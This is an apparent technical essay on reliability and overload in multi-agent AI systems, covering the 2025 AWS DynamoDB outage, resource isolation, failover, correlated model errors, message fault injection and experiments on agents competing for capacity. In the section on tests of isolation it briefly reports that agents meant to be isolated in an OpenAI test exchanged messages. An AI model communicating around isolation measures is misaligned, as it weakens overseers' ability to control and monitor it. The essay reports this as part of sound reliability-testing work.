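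Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a defect in the software that maintains network addresses for its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia, so AI agents did not cause it.

The program that updated these addresses ran as three copies, each in a different group of data centres, so that updates could continue if one group failed. But all three wrote to the same record. On the night of the outage, one copy was running late. After it had checked that its list was the newest, another copy installed a newer one. The late copy then overwrote the newer list with its older one, which the other copy deleted as out of date. This left the record empty, and the software could not repair it.

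From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not connect to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but other AWS services that depended on the database took much longer to recover. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, could not start new ones, although existing servers kept running. When EC2 could start servers again, their network settings arrived late. Automatic health checks then marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. As a result, Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, lost part of its capacity.

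The outage also disrupted AI services, including ChatGPT, the search service Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ (SiliconANGLE, *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline*, 2025). CyberInsider reported that Perplexity's chief executive named AWS as the root cause. Tom's Guide (2025) reported sign-on trouble at OpenAI that affected both ChatGPT and the API. An operator who kept Perplexity as a backup for OpenAI could therefore have lost both at once.

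Throttling helped EC2 recover. Once DynamoDB was back, EC2's management system had to re-establish contact with a very large number of physical machines. The attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, so the system made no progress, which fits the definition of a metastable failure. At 4:14 a.m., engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, which cleared its queues. By 5:28 a.m., it had re-established contact with every machine. AWS describes the two measures together, so it is unclear how much throttling contributed compared with the restarts.

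Throttling also prolonged the disruption for some customers. Many requests for new servers still failed with a "request limit exceeded" error, and engineers only began relaxing the limits at 11:23 a.m. On Lambda, they throttled background work to prioritize calls where someone was waiting for an answer.

Isolation between AWS regions only partly worked. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. But some customers could not sign in to other regions. Redshift, a data-analysis service, rejected certain logins worldwide because a defect made it call an identity service in Northern Virginia.

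### Pools, cells and shuffle sharding

The simplest form of isolation is a reserved pool for each class of agent. *AGENTREL08-BP03 Architect agent systems with resource isolation and contention mitigation*, part of AWS's current guidance for agent systems, recommends running agents of different priority in separate environments so that background agents can't take resources from those that serve users.

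Agents in separate environments may still compete for the same model because Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that provides models, shares its capacity across a customer's whole account. AWS therefore also recommends tracking each agent's token use and buying reserved model capacity for agents that need predictable response times. The guidance includes no measurements of its effect.

A cell is a copy of a service that handles a fixed fraction of its users. If one customer's requests crash every server they reach, dividing eight servers into four cells of two limits the damage to a quarter of customers. Each cell needs its own spare capacity, as a talk at Conf42 (2021), a reliability engineering conference, points out. When one server fails, its cell loses half its capacity, whereas a common pool of eight would lose an eighth.

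Shuffle sharding makes the cells overlap. Each customer gets two of the eight workers, so there are 8 × 7/2, or 28, possible pairs. If customers are spread evenly over the pairs and one customer's requests crash both of its workers, 1/28 of customers, including that one, lose both workers.

| Workers a customer has in common with the faulty one | Pairs, of 28 | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
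| Both | 1 | Loses the service |
| One | 12 | Keeps one worker |
| None | 15 | Keeps both workers |

AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) gives a scope of impact of 1/28 of customers when each is assigned two of eight workers, compared with 1/4 for four separate cells. The 1/28 counts only customers who lose both their workers when two fail. Another 43 percent lose one, and they avoid failed requests only if their software switches to the other. Each of the six surviving workers then receives about 29 percent more load, so they must normally run below about 78 percent of capacity.

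The protection weakens quickly if several customers cause trouble at once. Two faulty customers that share no workers crash four workers and disable six of the 28 pairs. Three such customers crash six workers and disable 15 pairs, so more than half of all customers lose the service. Brooker also says the isolation is strong only if few customers are noisy. Agents that run the same model may not meet this condition, since a bad update could make many customers' agents misbehave on the same day.

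Brooker suggests sending each request to the shorter of the customer's queues and changing the assignments from time to time, so that nobody shares with a noisy customer for long. Changing assignments helps against excess load, but it could do harm if a customer's requests crash workers, because each change would expose new workers to those requests.

### One hundred agents and twenty slots

Isolation has a price even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose 100 agents are each active 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, and each active agent needs one slot on a server. On average, ten are active. A common pool of 20 slots is too small only when at least 21 are active at once, which has probability

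Σ (100 choose i) 0.1^i 0.9^(100 − i), summed from i = 21 to 100,

or about 0.08 percent.

If the operator divides the agents into ten groups of ten and gives each group two slots, a group is overloaded whenever three or more of its agents are active. This has probability

1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9^8,

or about 7 percent. The chance that at least one of the ten groups is overloaded is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. The split does so much worse because a busy group can't use the idle slots of a quiet one. Adding slots reduces the problem, but it takes many of them.

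| Arrangement | Total slots | Share of time when some group is overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| One common pool | 20 | 0.08% |
| Ten pools of two | 20 | 52% |
| Ten pools of three | 30 | 12% |
| Ten pools of four | 40 | 1.6% |
| Ten pools of five | 50 | 0.15% |

Suppose a fault traps one group's ten agents in a loop, and each constantly keeps two calls open. In a common pool, they can hold all 20 slots and lock out the other 90 agents. Separate pools limit them to their own group's two slots, so the other groups continue as before.

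For those 90 agents, a common pool is full 0.08 percent of the time normally and nearly all the time while a group is out of control. A separate pool is full 7 percent of the time in either case. Splitting the pool therefore reduces the time agents face a full pool only if some group is out of control for about 7 percent of the time, or more than an hour and a half a day. But when a separate pool overflows, usually only one agent has to wait for a slot, while a runaway group in a common pool can stop all 90 agents until someone intervenes. An operator who can tolerate short waits but not a long stoppage may prefer separate pools even if runaways are rare.

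A quota within the common pool provides most of both benefits. If no group may hold more than five of the 20 slots, at least one agent has to wait about 0.2 percent of the time in normal operation. During a runaway, the other 90 agents share the remaining 15 slots, and at least one of them has to wait less than 2 percent of the time. A quota only protects against agents that take too many slots, so all 100 agents still stop if the pool's own software fails.

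### Failover that spreads the overload

When a domain fails, many systems automatically redirect its work to the others (failover), which can overload them. Google describes this happening among copies of one service, where one copy fails from overload and increases the load on the rest until they all fail.

Google's *Handling Overload* describes a data centre that runs 100 copies of a program, each able to handle 500 requests a second, for a total of 50,000. Suppose three such centres each receive 35,000 requests a second. If one fails and the others share its traffic, each receives 52,500, which is 2,500 more than it can handle. If another then fails, the last one receives 105,000. With n equal domains, the remaining ones can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity. The limit is half for two domains, two-thirds for three and 90 percent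 for ten.

Google recommends never sending a data centre more traffic than it can handle. With that limit, the two remaining centres in the example could serve 100,000 of the 105,000 requests and refuse the rest. These limits may not prevent overload in a very large system, so Google also advises building programs that can redirect requests, return simpler results and handle errors.

During the AWS outage, failover removed capacity that still worked. The health checks alternated between success and failure, which overloaded the system that ran them. The resulting delays triggered automatic failover, which left some applications with too few servers for their traffic. Engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy equipment back into service. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover.

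### Two providers with a common cause

An agent with a second model provider can keep working when the first is down, unless both fail together. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt a standard engineering model of common-cause failure to groups of agents. Let θ be a component's probability of failure, θ_min that of the most reliable component, and γ the share of θ_min that comes from a common cause. Then

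θ_c = γ θ_min and θ_i = (θ − θ_c)/(1 − θ_c),

where θ_c is the probability that the common cause brings down every component, and θ_i is the probability that a component fails for its own reasons when the common cause is absent.

The same approach works for providers. If two are equally reliable, both are down with probability

θ_c + (1 − θ_c) θ_i².

Suppose each of two providers is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, they would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime had a common cause, such as a fault at a cloud company they both use, θ_c would be 0.0005 and they would be down together for about 4.6 hours a year. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and Tunctürk and colleagues also vary γ without measuring it.

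Their model also includes the component that combines the agents' answers. If it fails with probability θ_V, and too many agents fail with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ. A router that switches between providers can also stop the whole system if it fails. If the router is down 0.1 percent of the time, the agent in the example has no model for about 13 hours a year. Adding providers could not reduce that below about nine hours, the router's own downtime.

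Tunctürk and colleagues applied the model to a task in which three language models read hazard statements from web pages about nine chemical substances. A program kept each statement that a majority reported. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in seven of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The vote failed in one of 70, which was better than the two weaker models but not better than GPT-5-mini. Its only failure came when Gemini was unavailable and one of the other two models left out a statement, because the outage had removed the protection against another model's mistake.

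### Different models with similar mistakes

The repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment found that programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how much this limits majority voting, using programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Voting gained less than half of what it would have gained if failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Combining different models still worked better than combining several programs from the same model.

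*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar limit with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best model on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote could not identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

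Models from different companies can also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models. Some of the questions may have appeared in their training data, but the correlation was about the same without those questions.

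An operator can't easily predict from a model's description how independent its errors will be from another model's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, features such as company, architecture, size and accuracy explained only 34 to 62 percent of the variation in how much pairs of models agreed on errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared as many errors as one from the same family. Replacing a model's judgement helped most when the replacement made different errors, whatever its family, although this pattern rests on only six combinations.

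Testing models in pairs may underestimate how often they fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on mathematics problems and found that joint failures were 2.25 times as common as a statistical model based on all the pairwise correlations predicted. Nearly all models seem to fail on some problems for the same reason, which pairwise correlations do not reveal.

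None of these studies measured outages or load. Two models that make the same mistakes can still have outages at different times if they run on separate infrastructure. A second provider is therefore likely to protect agents better against an outage than against a wrong answer.

### How bad messages spread between agents

Agents that run on separate infrastructure can still pass faults to one another in their messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages between agents, a method known as fault injection. They ran 100 tasks, including web shopping and software repair, with three models and three arrangements of agents:

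- In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence passes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks its evidence and makes the decision.
- The flat arrangement is like the sequential one, but the worker's evidence also goes directly to the deciding agent.

With faults, the flat arrangement completed 53.0 percent of tasks, the sequential one 3.3 percent and the hierarchical one 3.2 percent. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults that occurred after the worker had gathered its evidence. When a message was lost at that stage, the flat arrangement's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of either of the others. When a fault affected an earlier request or observation, the difference was less than one percentage point, because both paths then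 depended on the same damaged information.

The overall figures probably exaggerate the flat arrangement's advantage in ordinary use. In the main test, five of the six kinds of fault affected evidence on its way from the worker, where the flat arrangement has a second path. The test could also count a correct answer as a failure if the required evidence had not arrived, which lowered the scores of arrangements with only one path.

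Changing the model helped much less than changing the arrangement. In matched runs, switching to a different model fixed 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failures, while switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent.

The second path did little to prevent silent failures, meaning those that gave no immediate warning. Across all fault types, they occurred in 17.6 percent of sequential runs and 16.6 percent of flat runs. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2 percent of the resulting failures were silent.

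Zhou and colleagues then added protection against lost and duplicate messages, and a program that checked the evidence and requested it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with and without these protections.

| Messages the fault reached | Sequential, without and with protection | Flat, without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
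| First delivery and repeat deliveries | 0 and 0 | 18 and 18 |
| Every path | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Recovery therefore required at least one path that the fault had not reached.

More connections can do harm if an agent is wrong. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instructed one agent in a group to give a wrong answer to questions the group had previously answered correctly. The error changed the group's final answer most often when every agent could communicate with all the others. Arranging the agents in a chain reduced this effect by up to 19 percent. The two studies are compatible, because an extra path protects against a faulty connection but gives a faulty agent another way to spread its mistake. An operator needs to know which fault is more likely before adding a path.

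### Shared control and tests of isolation

Separate pools and providers offer little protection if one program controls all the agents. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* warns that if the control plane (the system that assigns and tracks work) fails, every agent fails with it. It recommends storing each task's state durably and designing agents to finish their current work while the control plane is briefly unavailable.

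*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness, found in published records of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a model provider's content filter rejected a request from the agent that directed the others, which ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The records mostly list one of the other agents as the cause of the failure.

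AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* says operators often set up a fallback but never test it, then discover the gaps during a real incident. AWS recommends regular tests that make components fail on purpose, and advises customers to confirm for themselves that agents keep working when one group of data centres has trouble. Tests should also cover communication between agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026, agents supposed to be isolated in an OpenAI test exchanged messages.

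Disabling one domain and checking all the others can reveal dependencies missing from a design diagram. For example, blocking calls to the identity service in Northern Virginia would probably have exposed the Redshift defect before the outage did.

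## Testing groups of three to fifty agents

A test of isolation needs only a few agents in each failure domain. Testing whether a group of agents will overload a service is harder, because the result can change with the group's size.

### Ten agents or a hundred

Suppose a service has one slot for every two agents, and each agent requests a slot with probability 0.4 in every round. Average demand is then 80 percent of capacity. If N agents decide independently, their requests exceed capacity with probability

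Σ (N choose i) 0.4^i 0.6^(N − i), summed from i = N/2 + 1 to N.

If agents decide independently, the chance that they overload the service is about 17 percent for 10 agents but 2 percent for 100, because the share requesting a slot varies less in a larger group. A test with 10 agents would therefore exaggerate the risk for 100. But if the agents always decide alike, the chance is 40 percent at any group size, because either all of them request a slot or none do.

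Most groups fall between these extremes. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of total demand as

N p (1 − p)(1 + (N − 1) r),

where p is the probability that an agent requests a slot and r is the correlation between two agents' choices. A small correlation matters far more in a large group. With r = 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times that of independent agents if there are 10, and 10.9 times if there are 100. For 100 agents, the standard deviation rises from about 5 requests to 16, although capacity is only 10 above average demand.

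A correlation of 0.1 could arise if the agents all make the same choice in one round out of ten and decide independently in the rest. The table shows how often demand would exceed capacity.

| How agents decide | 4 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 17% | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Alike in one round out of ten | 20% | 19% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Always alike | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

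With 10 agents, occasional agreement adds only 2 percentage points to the overload rate, which a test of 500 rounds could easily miss. With 100 agents, it triples that rate, and some overloads then bring 100 requests for 50 slots. An operator who mistook the 10 agents for independent ones would therefore underestimate the risk for 100. Measuring the variance of demand would avoid this mistake, because agreement nearly doubles the variance for 10 agents, from 2.4 to 4.6, and 500 rounds are enough to detect that.

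Tests of small groups can also miss oscillation. In the linear model of agents that correct their demand, three agents that each correct 5 percent of an excess settle even when their reports are nine rounds old, but 50 such agents oscillate even with fresh reports.

The agents' choices may depend on group size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated groups in which random pairs of agents scored points when both chose the same word from two options. The choice probabilities came from four language models. With one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The size above which a group always settled on the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

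*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found less change, with agents' tendency to follow the majority staying about the same or rising slightly between groups of 20 and 500. Both studies concern agreement, so they do not show at what group size agents would start to behave differently on a service with limited capacity.

### Four agents and two slots

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four language-model agents compete for one or two slots. In each round, every agent either requested a slot or held back, without communicating. The agents knew how many agents and slots there were, and saw the total demand from the last five to ten rounds. An agent gained a point if it requested a slot and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise, it lost a point.

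With four agents and two slots, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) exceeded capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had flipped a fair coin, the rate would have been 31.25 percent.

The authors warn that their comparison of large and small models is not fully controlled. Their 43 runs also differed in group size, capacity, the personalities that prompts gave the agents, and the method of adding randomness. They report no confidence intervals for the two rates. Personality had a large effect. When three large-model agents competed for one slot, they overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds if all were cautious and in 89 percent if all were optimistic.

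Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents failed because they reasoned alike, but the scoring may explain part of the result. An agent that holds back when there is room loses a point, which encourages it to request a slot. In the four-agent game's symmetric equilibrium, each agent requests a slot with probability 0.65. Requests then exceed two slots in 57 percent of rounds, even though the agents choose independently. The small models did slightly better than this.

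Even the large models' overload rate could occur without correlated choices, because independent agents that each request a slot 74 percent of the time would also overload capacity in 72.5 percent of rounds. A test therefore has to report both how often agents request slots and how strongly their choices correlate. In the groups of three with a shared personality, the correlations were close to zero, which suggests that those agents overloaded capacity mainly by requesting slots too often.

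Two of the paper's figures also conflict if they come from the same runs. The paper classifies 19 of 20 agents from large-model experiments with four agents as a type that contributed to overload in 21 percent of rounds on average. But overloading two slots takes at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that agents contributed to overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average.

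### Seven small models and the capacity ratio

Johnson also ran a similar game alone, described in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), so the two studies are not independent evidence. Johnson used seven agents built on small models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, and varied capacity from one slot to six. Each model received recent demand as a string of digits, and its probabilities for the next digit served as a forecast. A separate program converted that forecast into a probability of requesting a slot.

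Johnson varied whether the agents had identical or different models, and whether their behaviour was fixed or they could learn. Agents that learned could adjust how far they followed or opposed their model's forecast. In the most elaborate version, agents with similar tendencies also formed groups.

The effect of diversity and learning depended on the capacity ratio, C/N, the number of slots divided by the number of agents. They increased overload when the ratio was below about 0.5 and reduced it at higher ratios, almost to zero once the ratio passed 0.6. Identical agents that learned did worst when slots were scarce, because all seven could move together. In further tests with 11 and 15 agents, the change occurred at about the same ratio. The main conditions with different models each had 20 runs of 500 rounds.

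Johnson's best performer under scarcity is, according to the methods section, a group of agents that each request a slot with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. Someone has to know both numbers to set that probability, so the group is in effect using an admission rule that each agent applies to itself. Johnson describes the group as identical models and recommends cheap, identical software when capacity is scarce, but seven identical cheap models without the rule might do much worse.

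The rule is also a weak form of admission control. With seven agents and two slots, demand still exceeds capacity in about 32 percent of rounds. Lowering the probability from 2/7 to 1/7 would cut that to about 6.5 percent, but it would also reduce average demand to one slot. A gate at the service that admitted two requests per round would prevent overload without reducing demand this way.

The benefit of diversity and learning above a ratio of 0.5 may partly reflect lower demand. Average demand under the coin-flipping rule always equals capacity. In the most elaborate groups, average demand stayed at about three or four requests even when more slots were free. Comparing overload rates alone therefore favours agents that leave capacity idle.

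An agent can also score well while receiving little service. When the most elaborate groups competed for one slot, they overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet agents that followed their model's forecast gained a point in 84.2 percent. Only agents that hold back gain a point in an overloaded round, so these agents must have gained most of their points by holding back and may have received little service.

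### Fifty agents and one warning

A single sentence can change how similar agents' choices are. In Ezaki and colleagues' road-choice experiment of September 2026, 50 agents running GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads each day. Travel on a road took 20 + 80n/N minutes, where n was the number of agents on that road and N was the total number of agents. The average travel time was lowest, at 60 minutes, when the agents split evenly.

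Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and in some conditions all the agents received the same daily message. When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average travel time was 64 minutes. When the message included one more sentence, warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road and might crowd it, about 96 percent of agents used the same road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

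Groups without a daily message had almost the same average, 96 minutes, but for a different reason. Nearly every agent changed roads each day, so the crowd moved back and forth. An operator who saw only the averages could not tell the two failures apart. Less frequent switching would reduce this back-and-forth movement but worsen the failure in groups with a daily message.

The researchers continued all ten runs from round 60 to round 100, and none recovered from the effect of the warning. In other runs, at round 31, they replaced the tip and the warning with the previous day's travel times. Nearly all the agents then moved to the other road at once, and average travel time that day was still 94 to 100 minutes. It fell to between 67 and 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50, so a test that ended immediately after the change would have missed the improvement.

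The researchers also varied how many agents in a group of 20 received the tip and the warning, while the rest received travel times.

| Agents warned, of 20 | Average travel time, minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

Warning a few agents helped because the two messages had opposite effects. About 70 percent of agents that received travel times chose the less-crowded road, compared with 4 percent of warned agents, so a mixture brought the group closer to an even split. The behaviour of uniform groups did not fully predict that of mixed ones. With five warned agents, a road's share differed from half by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with a predicted 3.

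The model and its settings also mattered. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model settled on one road. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning when it used low or medium reasoning effort. But GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone, so an operator can't assume that a newer model or more reasoning will prevent crowding.

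### Fifteen agents and five people

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 480 people to play in groups of 20. In the 12 groups without AI agents, people split almost evenly between the roads and averaged about 62 minutes, with or without the warning. Another 24 groups combined people with GPT-5.4-mini agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning.

| AI agents, of 20 players | Average for the group, minutes | Average for people, minutes | Average for AI agents, minutes |
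|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. The agents kept avoiding the road named in the tip, and people learned to take it, choosing it 95 percent of the time by the last ten rounds. The group average of 71 minutes was well below the roughly 96 minutes of all-AI groups, but it did not show that the agents averaged over 36 minutes more than the people.

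If some customers of a shared service delegated to agents, those customers might bear this loss. Ezaki and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for further tests. They ran only eight groups of each composition, and the number of agents in a group was linked to when its participants joined.

### A plan for testing a group

The results above suggest that a test should use the group as the unit of replication, because agents that share a service affect one another. The main road-choice test recorded 118,000 decisions, but they came from 40 runs, ten for each condition. The 122,400 responses in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment with GPT agents on a circle came from only six starting arrangements.

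A useful design is to test groups in matched pairs, with the two groups in each pair differing in one setting. If the difference in outcome has the same direction in all n pairs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2^(1 − n), so a p-value below 5 percent requires at least six pairs. The pairs should be spread over several dates, because commercial models may answer the same prompt differently from one week to the next.

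The test should vary four settings:

- **Group size.** Capacity should grow with the number of agents, so that the capacity ratio stays the same. HiveMind's mock-server scenarios went from 5 to 50 agents under one request limit, which changed both at once.
- **Capacity ratio.** The range should include ratios at which average demand is below, near and above capacity.
- **Feedback delay.** Reports should range from current ones to ones old enough that the linear model predicts oscillation.
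- **Similarity of agents.** Groups can differ in their mix of models or in how much of their input they share. In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, regrouping the same random numbers changed only whether agents in a group shared a number.

Testing every combination of three values for each of the four settings takes 81 conditions, or 486 groups at six groups per condition. Changing one setting at a time takes only nine conditions, but it can miss effects that depend on two settings together. In Johnson's experiment, the effect of diversity and learning reversed as the capacity ratio changed. In the linear model, the longest safe delay depends on group size. Testing every combination of capacity ratio with similarity, and of group size with delay, takes 17 conditions, or 102 groups, because the two sets share one baseline condition.

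Simulation can reduce the computation needed to test large groups. Flint and colleagues checked their method against direct runs, then measured each model's choice probabilities once and used them to simulate the agents. In the server experiment, choice probabilities measured in some groups also predicted the average results of other groups. But a forecast can fail when agents respond to the results of one another's earlier choices, as it did for the mixed road groups, so an operator should still run some full-size groups.

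New work should keep arriving throughout the test. If each agent has a fixed list of jobs, demand eventually stops, and a service that would have stayed overloaded appears to recover. Zhang and Wang avoided this with open-loop load, in which requests arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished. In a realistic test with agents, only the arrival of new tasks would be open-loop, because each agent waits for an answer before making its next call.

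The test also has to continue long after the trigger. If a surge leaves B seconds of work and new calls use a share u of capacity, the backlog takes at least B/(1 − u) seconds to clear. At 60 percent load, Zhang and Wang's backlog needed about 455 seconds, well within the 720 seconds they observed. At 80 percent load, it would have needed 910 seconds, so the same test could not have distinguished slow recovery from no recovery.

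Finally, the test should count refused, late and delivered work separately, and record who bears each loss. A recovered service may still have lost many calls from the surge. The overload rate can also be low while some agents get no service. Mori and Johnson classified about a quarter of their agents as conservative. These agents rarely requested a slot, and their longest wait for one averaged 73.5 rounds. The test should also measure idle capacity, since agents can avoid overload by asking for too little.

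### What the published tests cover

No test in the table meets all these requirements.

| Test | Agents in a group | Runs or groups per condition | Settings varied | New work keeps arriving | Unserved work carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveMind (Agyemang and colleagues) | 5 to 50 | No repeats reported | Group size and capacity ratio, together | No | Yes |
| Overloaded model server (Zhang and Wang) | None, only separate calls | 1 to 4 | Size of the surge | Yes | Yes |
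| Two servers (Ezaki and colleagues) | 16 | 12 or 24 | Capacity ratio, delay, similarity | No | Yes |
| Slots, commercial models (Mori and Johnson) | 3 or 4 | 43 runs in total | Group size, capacity ratio and similarity, together | Yes | No |
| Slots, small models (Johnson) | 7, 11 or 15 | 20 in the main test | Group size, capacity ratio, similarity | Yes | No |
| Two roads (Ezaki and colleagues) | 20 or 50 | 3 to 10 | Group size, similarity | Yes | No |

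In the slot and road games, new demand arrives every round, but an agent that fails in one round doesn't add to demand in the next. These games can therefore show crowding and oscillation, but not a growing backlog. The server experiment carries refused jobs forward, but it starts with all 16 jobs and ends after four rounds.

Zhang and Wang's test comes closest on load, length of observation and counts of delivered and late work. But a load generator made its calls, so it can't show how agents would respond to a refusal or a late report. The road-choice experiment gives the best evidence of who bears the loss, because it reports travel times separately for people and agents.

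Only the server experiment varied the age of reports, and it had no continuing arrivals, so none of the six tests shows whether agents that overreact to late reports would also create a backlog that retries sustain. An operator could test this by replacing Zhang and Wang's load generator with groups of agents and delaying the reports they receive about the server's load.
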